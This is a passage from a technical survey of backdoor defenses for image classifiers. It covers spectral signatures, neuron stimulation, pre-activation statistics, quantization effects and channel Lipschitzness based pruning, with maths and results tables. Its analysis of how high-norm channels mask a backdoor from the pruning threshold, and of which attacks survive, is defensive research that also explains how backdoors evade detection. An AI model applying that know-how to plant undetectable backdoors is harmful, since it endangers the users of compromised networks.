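σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group, in any direction. When the condition holds, some threshold wrongly flags less than a share ε of the clean images and misses less than a share ε of the poisoned ones. To meet the condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart if 5 percent of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1 percent is. The constants are not the best possible, and the method may work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

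On CIFAR-10, the researchers used small marks as triggers, some of them a single pixel, and added 250 or 500 mislabeled images to a target class. The method often removed every poisoned image. In its least successful run on a ResNet, 57 of 250 remained. Even then, the retrained network assigned only 2 percent of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2 percent for a network trained on clean data. The original backdoor in that run was weak, with a success rate of 74.2 percent. That fits the explanation, since a network that has learned a trigger less well should separate the images that carry it less clearly.

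Like activation clustering, spectral signatures require separation within a class but no particular arrangement of neurons, and both methods are weak when there is little separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack against which spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process source code.

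Neither method is much use to someone who downloads a finished network, because the supplier keeps any poisoned images, and an attack like DFBA uses none. Abbasi and colleagues consider such filters effective against many mislabeled and patch-style poisons, but recommend checking a network's origin and integrity when an attacker may have tampered with the weights.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

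A defender who has only the network can change a neuron's activation directly and see how the output changes. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this idea, called *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation). They run a clean image through the network, set one neuron at a time to a series of activation levels, and record each class's score at each level. If raising a neuron's activation sharply increases one class's score whatever the image shows, they treat the neuron as suspect.

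In the earlier example, the target class is 8 points behind the leading class on an image. If one neuron can supply those 8 points, raising its activation will change the prediction to the target class, and the same will happen on images of dogs, trucks and ships. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, because stimulating the neuron replaces the trigger. The neuron also doesn't have to be silent on clean images, which avoids the main problem with Fine-Pruning.

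A suspicious neuron may be benign. For example, a neuron that detects antlers could correctly raise the score for "deer" on any image. The detector therefore tries to construct an input pattern that activates the neuron and causes the misclassification. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that includes this work, describes this reconstruction as the step that confirms a neuron is compromised. For more complex triggers, it adds a comparison intended to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature of the target class.

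Liu, Lee and colleagues report detection rates above 90 percent in most of their tests across six datasets, using one clean image per class. They also report much better results than Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class. Neural Cleanse needed many images and worked well only for small triggers. Artificial Brain Stimulation outputs a verdict on whether the network has a backdoor, with a reconstructed trigger as evidence. The obvious response to finding a backdoor is to reject the network, but a defender could also use the trigger to repair it.

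This approach depends heavily on a few neurons carrying the backdoor. If 512 neurons each contribute 0.016 points, raising any one neuron's contribution a hundredfold adds only about 1.6 points, which doesn't change the prediction. Testing neurons in groups would help, but the number of possible groups is enormous. Adversarial neuron pruning, a later method, disturbs many neurons at once.

### Comparing distributions before the ReLU

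Two neurons with the same average activation can differ greatly in how their values are spread, and ReLU removes the part of that spread below zero. *Pre-Activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks at a neuron's pre-activation, the sum it computes just before the ReLU. The paper found that in backdoor neurons, the pre-activations for clean and poisoned images have clearly different means and variances.

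One of their two scores is the differential entropy of a neuron's pre-activations, which measures how spread out and shapeless their distribution is. If some of the images are poisoned, a backdoor neuron's pre-activations form two humps, one for clean images and one for poisoned images. When rescaled to the same variance, a distribution with two distant humps has lower entropy than a bell curve, so unusually low entropy suggests a backdoor neuron.

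The other score compares a neuron's distribution on clean images with one reconstructed from statistics of the poisoned data. Batch normalization makes this possible because the network stores each channel's mean and variance from training, including the effect of any poisoned images. Suppose a channel's pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 10 and variance 1 on poisoned images, which make up 5 percent of the data. The stored mean will be about 0.5 and the stored variance about 5.75. A defender who runs clean images through the network and measures 0 and 1 will notice the discrepancy without needing any poisoned images.

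The repair prunes the flagged neurons. In the layers the researchers plotted, both scores picked out the neurons most sensitive to the backdoor, but they also flagged some others, and pruning those can reduce accuracy on clean images. Pruning by these scores still requires the backdoor to rely on a limited set of neurons that can be removed, though those neurons no longer have to be quiet on clean images. The comparison with stored statistics also requires those statistics to be genuine, but they come with the network, so a malicious supplier controls them.

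### Detection after quantization

A detector can also fail because the user has quantized the network, which means storing its weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Companies often do this before deployment to save memory and time. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detectors before and after quantization. They trained one backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, and the poisoning rate was 10 percent.

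The five detectors were Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, spectral signatures, a version of Fine-Pruning, and STRIP. STRIP mixes an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. Applying each detector to two networks gave ten tests at each precision.

| Weights | Detections by Neural Cleanse | Detections by the other four | Attack success rate (CIFAR-10 / GTSRB) | Clean accuracy (CIFAR-10 / GTSRB) |
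|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 8-bit | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 4-bit (simulated) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 91.0% / 99.3% | 52.7% / 95.6% |

The overall detection rate fell from 20 percent at full precision to 0 percent at 8 bits, and was 10 percent at 4 bits. Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization defeats all the defenses they tested. The figures support this only for Neural Cleanse, because the other four defenses had already missed both backdoors at full precision.

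Their failure at full precision is also weak evidence against the original methods. In the protocol that Pandey and Ye describe, each detector receives the network and a clean reference set. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned images in the training data, but a clean set contains none. The protocol's version of Fine-Pruning raises an alarm if more than 0.1 percent of neurons are dormant on clean data, whereas the original method prunes those neurons and fine-tunes the network. Clean networks can have many dormant neurons too.

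On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the smallest patch Neural Cleanse found for the target class had a size of 215.6, while the median over all classes was 282.1, so the target class stood out. On the 8-bit network, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights removes the gradients the search needs to tell which small changes to the patch would help. The ten identical values do suggest that the search failed. The backdoor was as effective after rounding as before, and the attacker had done nothing to hide it from the detector.

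Pandey and Ye advise running detectors on the full-precision network before quantizing it. A user who receives only the 8-bit network can't do this.

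## Channel Lipschitzness: estimating sensitivity from the weights

Recording activations requires images, and a defender may have none they trust. In the paper that introduced trigger-activated change, Zheng and colleagues also proposed a way to choose which channels to prune using only the weights. They reasoned that a small trigger can change the prediction only if the channels that detect it are unusually sensitive to changes in the image, and that a channel's weights limit how sensitive it can be.

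### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. For a function g, it is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars mean Euclidean length. The function g(x) = 3x has a constant of 3 because it triples every difference. ReLU has a constant of 1. It leaves the difference between two positive numbers unchanged, and shrinks or removes the difference if either number is negative.

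A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias can also magnify differences between inputs. The bias cancels when we subtract one output from another, so only W matters. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm σ(W), the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, which equals W's largest singular value (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3, even though it halves some vectors.

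If one layer magnifies differences by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together magnify them by at most 6. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers therefore gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be far too high. Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. The product of the spectral norms is 10, but the two layers together never magnify a difference.

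Researchers accept loose bounds because the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### The bound for a single channel

Zheng and colleagues treat everything between the image and one channel as a single function, and call that function's Lipschitz constant the channel Lipschitz constant (CLC). They think limiting the whole network's Lipschitz constant is too strict a way to remove a backdoor, since only some channels may be responsible.

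The bound on the CLC follows from the rules above. Let x and x′ be two images, and let h and h′ be the activations they produce in layer l − 1, just before the channel we are examining.

1. Channel k in layer l computes wₖ · h + bₖ, where wₖ are its weights and bₖ is its bias. The bias cancels, so its output changes by at most ‖wₖ‖ · ‖h − h′‖.
2. Layer l − 1 multiplies its own input by a matrix and applies ReLU. The difference ‖h − h′‖ is therefore at most the matrix's spectral norm times the difference in that layer's input.
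3. Repeating the second step for each earlier layer leads back to the image and adds one spectral norm per layer.

The result is

CLCₖ ≤ ‖wₖ‖ · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · σ(W⁽²⁾) · … · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

and the right-hand side is the upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant, or UCLC.

Suppose two earlier layers have spectral norms of 2 and 3, and two channels in the third layer have weights of length 1.5 and 0.5. Their UCLCs are 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 and 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. All channels in a layer receive the same input, so they share the factor 2 × 3, and we can find the ratio of their UCLCs from the weight lengths alone. The shortcuts in a ResNet make the shared factor more complicated, but it still cancels when we compare channels in the same layer. It differs between layers, so Zheng and colleagues compare each channel only with others in its own layer.

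The factor that cancels is part of the bounds, and the true constants may be in a different order. Suppose the earlier layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1. Channel A reads only the first coordinate, with a weight of 0.5, and channel B reads only the second, with a weight of 2. Their true constants are 5 and 2, so A is more sensitive to the image. But their UCLCs are 5 and 20, so a defender who ranks channels by UCLC would suspect B.

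UCLC depends only on the weights between the image and the channel. Tajalli and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers, but the formula doesn't include those layers. A channel with almost no effect on the prediction can have a high UCLC.

### Batch normalization and convolution

Two features of real networks complicate the calculation. The first is batch normalization. Once training is over, its rescaling uses fixed values, so a defender can merge it with the convolution. If a channel has filter w, stored variance v and learned scale γ, the merged filter is

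w · γ / √v

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The stored average and the learned shift move all of the channel's outputs equally, so they don't affect its sensitivity.

Suppose two channels have a learned scale of 1, filters of length 0.5 and 1.0, and variances of 0.04 and 1. After merging, the lengths are 2.5 and 1.0, so the channel with the shorter original filter is more sensitive. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculate UCLC from the merged weights. They call their method data-free because the defender needs no images, although the stored variances come from the training data.

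Convolution is the other complication. It is a linear transformation, so we could write it as a matrix and compute the spectral norm, but the matrix would be enormous. In the digit classifier from the BadNets paper, a filter in the second layer has 400 weights, 25 for each of 16 input channels. It turns 16 grids of 12 by 12 activations into one grid of 8 by 8. The matrix for this one filter would have 64 rows and 2,304 columns, with the same 400 weights in every row and zeros everywhere else.

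Zheng and colleagues instead arrange each filter's weights in a small matrix, with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter (here, 16 by 25). They use the largest singular value of this matrix in place of the true norm, and report that the approximation gave acceptable results.

The approximation can be too low, so the computed value is not a guaranteed upper bound, despite its name. *Fantastic Four* (2019) proves that the true norm of a convolution is at most √(hw) times that of the rearranged matrix, where h and w are the filter's height and width. For a 3 by 3 filter, the factor is 3. If such a filter has one input channel and all nine weights are 1, its rearranged matrix has a norm of √9 = 3. But when a large image becomes uniformly brighter, the nine contributions add up, and the true norm is close to 9. If a second filter of the same size has one weight of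 3 and eight zeros, both norms are 3. The method would rate the two channels as equally sensitive, although the first can be almost three times as sensitive.

### What a trigger implies about a channel

Suppose a trigger changes the image by t and a channel's output by c, both measured as Euclidean lengths. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, c cannot exceed CLC · t, so

CLC ≥ c / t

This is true of any trigger in any network, however the attacker planted the backdoor. It also holds for averages, so a channel's TAC divided by the average size of the trigger is a lower bound on its CLC. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same idea to find lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of whole networks from a finite set of inputs.

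The Lipschitz constant a channel needs to react strongly to a trigger depends heavily on the trigger's size. The table uses the average Euclidean trigger sizes that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column gives the smallest constant that would let the channel's output change by 5. The 5 is an invented figure.

| Attack | Trigger size (t) | Smallest possible CLC if c = 5 |
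|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.525 | 9.5 |
| WaNet | 1.42 | 3.5 |
| Grond | 1.62 | 3.1 |
| BadNets | 2.84 | 1.8 |
| Blend | 4.92 | 1.0 |
| Narcissus (at test time) | 9.98 | 0.5 |
| DFST | 10.8 | 0.5 |

A channel needs at least 19 times as much sensitivity to react this strongly to BppAttack's trigger as it needs to react equally strongly to the Narcissus trigger. A large trigger can activate a channel that isn't very sensitive, so the argument for looking at sensitivity is strongest for faint triggers.

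Even for a faint trigger, the inequality doesn't imply that the channel will stand out in its layer. The CLC includes the magnification in all the earlier layers, but the defender compares only the last factor, the norm of the channel's own weights. Suppose ten earlier layers each have a spectral norm of 2, so together they could magnify a difference up to 1,024 times. A CLC of 9.5 then guarantees only that the norm of the channel's weights is at least 9.5/1,024, or about 0.009. If earlier layers have already amplified the trigger, a channel with ordinary weights can react strongly to it.

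A high CLC also doesn't imply that a channel responds to a trigger. The constant describes the worst possible change to the image, which may be unrelated to the trigger. Networks without backdoors can be very sensitive too, since imperceptible perturbations computed for a particular image can often change their predictions.

We therefore need evidence that channels responding to a trigger tend to have high UCLCs. Zheng and colleagues plotted UCLC against TAC for the channels in each of 20 layers of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They reported a strong correlation and found that most channels with extremely high TAC also had abnormally high UCLC. But they judged the correlation from the plots, without giving a coefficient, and the plots cover only one network and one trigger.

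Tajalli and colleagues compared whole networks instead of individual channels. When they ranked their 76 configurations by UCLC and by TAC, the two rankings had a correlation of only +0.05 across all datasets. This is consistent with the plots, because UCLC and TAC could be highest for the same channels within each network and still rank the networks differently. But a network's highest UCLC is a poor guide to how strongly its channels respond to the trigger. Like TAC, UCLC typically varied by about 17 percent between random seeds, and the ranking of the four retrained attacks was not consistent across seeds.

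### Pruning the outliers

The method that Zheng and colleagues built on UCLC is channel Lipschitzness based pruning, or CLP. It examines every convolutional layer in the same way:

1. Merge each filter with its batch normalization, arrange its weights in a matrix, and compute the largest singular value.
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation s of these values over all channels in the layer.
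3. Mark every channel whose value is greater than μ + u · s.

After going through all the layers, the defender prunes the marked channels and does no fine-tuning afterwards. The only setting is u, and Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

Suppose a layer has 64 channels. The values of 63 channels have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the last channel has a value of 2.0. Over all 64 channels, the mean is 1.016 and the standard deviation is 0.159. With u = 3, the threshold is 1.016 + 3 × 0.159, or about 1.49, so CLP prunes the last channel. It prunes no others unless one has an unusually high value. With u = 5, the threshold is 1.81, and the result is the same.

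The outlier raises the threshold, which would have been 1.3 without it. Several outliers can raise the threshold so much that CLP prunes none of them. If six of the 64 channels had a value of 2.0 and the other 58 were as before, the threshold for u = 3 would be about 2.01, and CLP wouldn't prune any of the six. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean. CLP can therefore never prune more than a tenth of a layer's channels with u = 3, or about 4 percent with u = 5. For a layer of 64 channels, the limits are six and two channels, respectively. The rule can work only if the backdoor relies on a small share of the channels in a layer.

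CLP also doesn't determine whether the network has a backdoor. It prunes every channel above the threshold, and a network without a backdoor will have some of those too. If the values in each layer followed a bell curve, about 0.13 percent would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. In ResNet-18, which has 4,800 convolutional channels, that would be about six channels.

The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) groups CLP with methods that score each part of a network by its contribution to the backdoor, but notes that CLP, unlike the others, uses the weights instead of data. *Clean & Compact* (2024), a later defense that also requires no data, likewise looks for sensitivity to the backdoor in the singular values of the weights. It combines this with low-rank decomposition, which approximates a layer's weights with fewer numbers, so that the repaired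 network also fits on devices with limited memory.

### The original results

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks with a poisoning rate of 10 percent. Besides attacks introduced earlier, they included an all-to-all version of BadNets, in which the trigger makes the network assign each image to the class after its true one. The Trojan attack optimizes its trigger to activate chosen neurons. The input-aware attack and SSBA generate a different trigger for each image. The table shows each result before and after pruning.

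| Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: attack success | Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 1.38% | 93.86% → 93.46% | 99.89% → 0.61% | 62.99% → 62.94% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89% → 1.06% | 94.60% → 93.69% | (not tested) | (not tested) |
| Trojan | 100% → 2.06% | 94.06% → 93.54% | 99.99% → 0.77% | 64.09% → 63.86% |
| Clean-label attack | 100% → 2.84% | 93.14% → 91.89% | 84.74% → 0.41% | 64.94% → 64.71% |
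| Blend | 99.62% → 1.90% | 94.17% → 94.07% | 99.70% → 0.74% | 63.30% → 63.12% |
| Input-aware | 97.91% → 9.88% | 93.87% → 92.78% | 98.28% → 8.70% | 61.40% → 59.09% |
| WaNet | 99.67% → 0.56% | 94.50% → 94.06% | 99.92% → 1.57% | 60.76% → 59.52% |
| SSBA | (not tested) | (not tested) | 99.78% → 0.42% | 66.51% → 63.49% |
| Average | 98.72% → 2.81% | 94.03% → 93.36% | 97.47% → 1.89% | 63.43% → 62.39% |

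On CIFAR-10, CLP lowered the average attack success rate from 98.72 to 2.81 percent and reduced clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove on both datasets. The largest accuracy loss was 3 points, for SSBA on Tiny ImageNet.

These were excellent results in 2022 for a method that used no images. Zheng and colleagues gave four competing defenses 500 clean images each on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate was 36.07 percent after fine-tuning, 39.29 percent after Fine-Pruning, and 18.23 percent after adversarial neuron pruning, which tests how the network's output changes when its neurons are disturbed. The closest competitor, neural attention distillation, fine-tunes the network with guidance from an already fine-tuned copy and left a rate of 4.30 percent.

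The comparison with these last two defenses needs some caution because, for three of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the paper reports the same clean accuracy and the same attack success rate for both, to two decimal places. Two different methods are very unlikely to match so closely three times, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. CLP's own figures don't depend on them. Other teams have since tested CLP against newer attacks, with less uniform results.

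CLP was also faster than the other methods, taking 2.87 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning, the next fastest, took 12.35 seconds on a GPU.

### Poisoning rates

Zheng and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 with u fixed at 3. The rows for 1 and 10 percent appear to be swapped in their results table, in both the preprint and the conference version. The row labeled 1 percent largely repeats the results of the main experiments, which used 10 percent. In the text, they also write that the clean-label attack at a 1 percent poisoning rate succeeds about 10 percent of the time after pruning, but the table has this figure in the 10 percent row.

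With the rows exchanged, the success rate of the clean-label attack after pruning was 2.84 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, 5.96 percent at 5 percent, and 10.04 percent at 1 percent. CLP worked less well against this attack when fewer images were poisoned. The other four attacks showed no steady trend, and their success rates after pruning never exceeded 6.42 percent. The labels as printed would mean that heavier poisoning makes the clean-label backdoor harder to remove, the opposite of what the text reports.

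### Choosing the threshold

A lower u prunes more channels, which removes more of the backdoor but risks removing channels that clean accuracy depends on. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 10 down to 0 on CIFAR-10. As they lowered u, the attack success rate generally fell to nearly zero before clean accuracy began to drop. This is better evidence for CLP than the results at a single setting, because it shows that the channels with the highest values mattered most to the backdoor and least to clean images.

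The width of the safe range depended on the attack. For Blend, any u between 3 and 5 worked about equally well. The range was narrowest for the clean-label attack, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that its backdoor channels had less extreme UCLCs than those of the other attacks. Near u = 0, the success rate of some attacks rose back to 100 percent. At u = 0, CLP removes every channel whose UCLC is above its layer's mean, and the damaged network may assign every image to the target class.

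The best value of u also depended on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues tested BadNets on six networks, two depths each of ResNet, VGG (an older design without shortcuts) and SENet (which adds learned weights for each channel). For VGG-16, the best u was about 9, which didn't work for the other architectures. At u = 9, CLP cannot prune anything in a layer of 64 channels, because no channel in it can be more than √63, or about 7.9, standard deviations above the mean. All of the pruning in VGG-16 must therefore have happened in its wider layers.

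Zheng and colleagues generally recommend setting u between 3 and 4, and describe CLP as robust to this choice. They based that recommendation on tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10, and used 5 themselves on Tiny ImageNet. They could also see the attack success rate at each value of u, which a defender cannot. BackdoorBench's *defense.clp*, a public implementation for researchers, also lets the user try a range of values and reports clean accuracy and attack success for each. A defender with some clean images could lower u until accuracy starts to fall, much as in Fine-Pruning, but the method would then no longer be data-free. A defender without any images has to trust that a value chosen on other networks will suit the one they received.

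## Where the channel Lipschitz test goes wrong without an adaptive attacker

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP) removes channels whose weights have an unusually large norm for their layer. This removes a backdoor only if few channels respond to the trigger and those channels have larger norms than the others. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, so CLP can fail even when the attacker doesn't know about it.

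### A large norm without a response

Suppose two channels each compute a weighted sum of the same three inputs, and the trigger adds (0, 0.5, 0.5) to those inputs.

| Channel | Weights | Norm | Change caused by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 |

Channel A has the larger norm but doesn't respond to the trigger. In a layer where most norms are close to 1.4, CLP would prune A and keep B. The backdoor would work as before, and clean accuracy would fall if A had been detecting something useful.

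If w is a channel's weights and t is the change the trigger makes to the channel's inputs, the channel's response is

w · t = ‖w‖ · ‖t‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and t. For channel A the angle is 90 degrees, so the response is zero. For B the angle is zero, so B responds as strongly as its norm allows. A defender can compute ‖w‖ from the weights, but needs the trigger to compute θ.

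In a real layer, the angle can matter more than the norm. A 3 by 3 filter that reads 64 channels has 576 weights. If w and t point in unrelated random directions, cos θ is typically around 1/√576, or 0.04. A filter that has learned to detect the trigger might have a cosine of 0.8, and would then respond about 19 times as strongly as an unrelated filter with the same norm. Directions in trained networks aren't random, so the figure of 19 is only illustrative, but it shows how a channel with ordinary weights can have an extreme response.

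BackdoorBench's documentation describes CLP as pruning by "the estimate of TAC", the trigger-activated change. A norm estimates TAC well only if training gives the trigger-detecting channels larger weights, not just weights that point in the right direction. Xu and Koffas think training does this, because a reliable backdoor needs strong activations. The plots by Zheng and colleagues support this view for one network with a BadNets backdoor.

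### How the threshold can miss a whole group

CLP sets its threshold at u standard deviations above the layer's mean norm. Each high-norm channel raises this threshold, so a large enough group of them can all fall below it, an effect statisticians call masking.

Suppose a share p of a layer's channels all have the same high norm H, and the rest all have the same low norm L. The mean is then L + p(H − L), and the standard deviation is (H − L)√(p(1 − p)). Each high-norm channel lies above the mean by

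(1 − p)(H − L) / [(H − L)√(p(1 − p))] = √((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations. The gap H − L cancels, so only the size of the group matters. In a layer of 512 channels with u = 3, CLP flags a group of 51, because √(461/51) is about 3.01. It flags none of a group of 52, because √(460/52) is about 2.97. Making the high norms a thousand times larger would not change this result.

| Channels in the layer | Largest group CLP flags with u = 3 | Largest group CLP flags with u = 5 |
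|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 2 |
| 128 | 12 | 4 |
| 256 | 25 | 9 |
| 512 | 51 | 19 |

These numbers come from applying the threshold formula to an idealized layer, not from an experiment. In a real layer, norms vary within both groups, which increases the standard deviation. A slightly smaller group can therefore also go unflagged, like the six channels out of 64 in the earlier example. But because norms vary within the high group, CLP may still flag its most extreme members.

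Harmless channels with high norms can also mask a backdoor channel. If 51 harmless channels in a layer of 512 have the same high norm, adding one backdoor channel with that norm raises the threshold above all 52, so the test flags none of them. A threshold based on the median would resist masking much better, because the median hardly changes until about half the channels have high norms. But it would also flag the 51 harmless channels, and pruning them could reduce the network's accuracy.

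Masking requires many high-norm channels, and it isn't clear how often ordinary backdoors produce them. In the BadNets network that Xu and Koffas examined, CLP changed only a few channels, which they considered relevant to the backdoor.

### UCLC in clean and backdoored networks

Tajalli and colleagues measured the upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC) for ResNet-18 networks on four datasets. The table compares a clean network with networks backdoored by seven attacks. If backdoors usually raised UCLC, the backdoored networks should have higher values. The poisoning rate was 5 percent, except for Narcissus on CIFAR-100 (0.7 percent) and Tiny ImageNet (0.4 percent), and for DFBA, which poisons no data.

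| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | 4.92 | 4.19 | 5.31 |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 4.64 | 4.52 | 6.22 |
| Blend | 6.49 | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 6.52 | 4.27 | 7.05 |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 8.76 | 7.90 | 8.82 |
| DFST | 6.16 | 4.28 | 4.35 | 6.29 |
| Narcissus | 7.37 | 6.19 | 4.28 | 5.41 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 17.7 | 21.17 | 18.7 |

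DFBA, which routes the backdoor through single channels, has values about three to five times those of the clean network on every dataset. BppAttack, which has the faintest trigger, also has consistently high values.

The other attacks give values much closer to those of the clean networks. On CIFAR-10, the values for BadNets, Blend and WaNet are 4 to 8 percent above the clean value, well within the typical variation of about 17 percent between random seeds. On CIFAR-100, the values for BadNets, Blend and DFST are below the clean value.

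Backdoored networks still show a weak tendency toward higher UCLC, since 24 of the 28 in the table have a higher value than the clean network for the same dataset. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and target classes, the lowest UCLC among the resulting 28 networks was 6.04, almost the same as the clean network's 6.09. But these comparisons all rely on one clean network per dataset, which could happen to have a low UCLC.

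A network with an unreliable backdoor can also have a high UCLC. Among the attacks that poison data, the highest UCLC on CIFAR-10 was 10.7, for a network trained with Adap-Patch at a 5 percent poisoning rate. That backdoor worked only 30.1 percent of the time.

We can't use these figures to predict what CLP will do, because each is the maximum over all of a network's layers, while CLP compares channels within a layer. Suppose most channels in an early layer have norms close to 1, the backdoor channel in that layer has a norm of 2, and harmless channels in a later layer have norms between 5.5 and 6.5. The network's UCLC would be 6.5 with or without the backdoor, but CLP would probably prune the backdoor channel. A network can also have a high UCLC that comes from a channel whose norm is normal for its layer, and CLP would probably keep that channel.

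Tajalli and colleagues also propose the TAC–UCLC product (TUP), a metric that requires the trigger. It multiplies a channel's UCLC by its TAC relative to the TAC in a clean network, so a channel with a high norm but no special response to the trigger gets a lower score. On CIFAR-10, TUP averaged over the last convolutional layer was 16.2 for BadNets and 3.68 for Blend, although their UCLCs were nearly equal. TUP was also more stable than UCLC, varying by about 7 percent between seeds and always ranking the four retrained attacks in the same order.

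They also checked indirectly whether parameter footprints matter in practice, by comparing footprints with the outcomes of ten defenses, including CLP, after adjusting for the dataset and the original attack success rate. Outcomes for pruning and repair methods were most closely associated with parameter metrics, although no metric predicted outcomes well for every defense.

### CLP on attacks it was not developed for

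Xu and Koffas tested CLP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 against 12 published attacks, none of which was designed to evade CLP. The last column gives the attack success rates after pruning that Zheng and colleagues originally reported for the five attacks both papers tested.

| Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Attack success after CLP, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 49.02% | 93.13% → 88.99% | 1.38% |
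| Blend | 100% → 0.54% | 94.42% → 90.30% | 1.90% |
| WaNet | 99.37% → 2.12% | 93.60% → 91.53% | 0.56% |
| Input-aware | 97.10% → 0.74% | 92.88% → 92.24% | 9.88% |
| Clean-label attack | 100% → 0.38% | 94.31% → 90.96% | 2.84% |
| AdvDoor | 100% → 6.13% | 93.97% → 89.22% | |
| BppAttack | 99.93% → 1.89% | 94.19% → 93.37% | |
| Narcissus | 99.64% → 97.82% | 93.58% → 93.19% | |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67% → 99.62% | 92.74% → 92.49% | |
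| SSDT | 90.30% → 1.20% | 93.70% → 93.66% | |
| DFST | 100% → 3.53% | 95.23% → 92.43% | |
| DFBA | 100% → 9.57% | 88.99% → 88.96% | |

AdvDoor uses a computer-optimized perturbation as its trigger, and SSDT uses triggers that vary between images and work only on images from chosen classes.

CLP cut the success rate of nine of the 12 attacks to below 10 percent, which is impressive for a method that uses no data. But it barely affected Narcissus and Adap-Blend, and left the BadNets backdoor working about half the time. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.67 points in the original CIFAR-10 experiments.

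These failures are fairly credible because Xu and Koffas were arguing that defenses that inspect the parameters can defeat existing attacks, so they had no obvious interest in finding failures. Under their 60 percent rule, the BadNets result even counts as a success for CLP.

The changes in clean accuracy suggest that CLP failed in different ways on different networks. On the BadNets network, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 4 points but left much of the backdoor in place, so at least some of the pruned channels had high norms and were useful on clean images, like channel A in the example above. On the Narcissus and Adap-Blend networks, accuracy fell by less than half a point and the backdoor was nearly unchanged, so CLP removed almost nothing that mattered for either. Masking could explain this, but so could backdoor channels with ordinary norms, and we can't tell which from the success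 rates.

The UCLC measurements don't explain which attacks survive CLP. Narcissus had a higher maximum UCLC on CIFAR-10 than Blend, WaNet and DFST, yet CLP removed those three but not Narcissus. The networks came from separate experiments, so this is only a rough comparison.

Trigger size doesn't fully explain CLP's failures either. Blend and Adap-Blend both mixed a second image into the whole picture at the same strength, but CLP removed only the Blend backdoor. Feature shift tuning, a fine-tuning method, did remove the Adap-Blend backdoor, cutting its success rate to 1.19 percent with clean accuracy at 90.91 percent.

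CLP did worse on larger and more varied datasets. Xu and Koffas tested eight of the attacks on the GTSRB traffic signs and on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used ResNet-18 for GTSRB and InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional design, for ImageNet200. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Attack | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: accuracy change | ImageNet200: attack success | ImageNet200: accuracy change |
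|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 0.47% | −0.81 | 91.03% → 64.86% | −9.91 |
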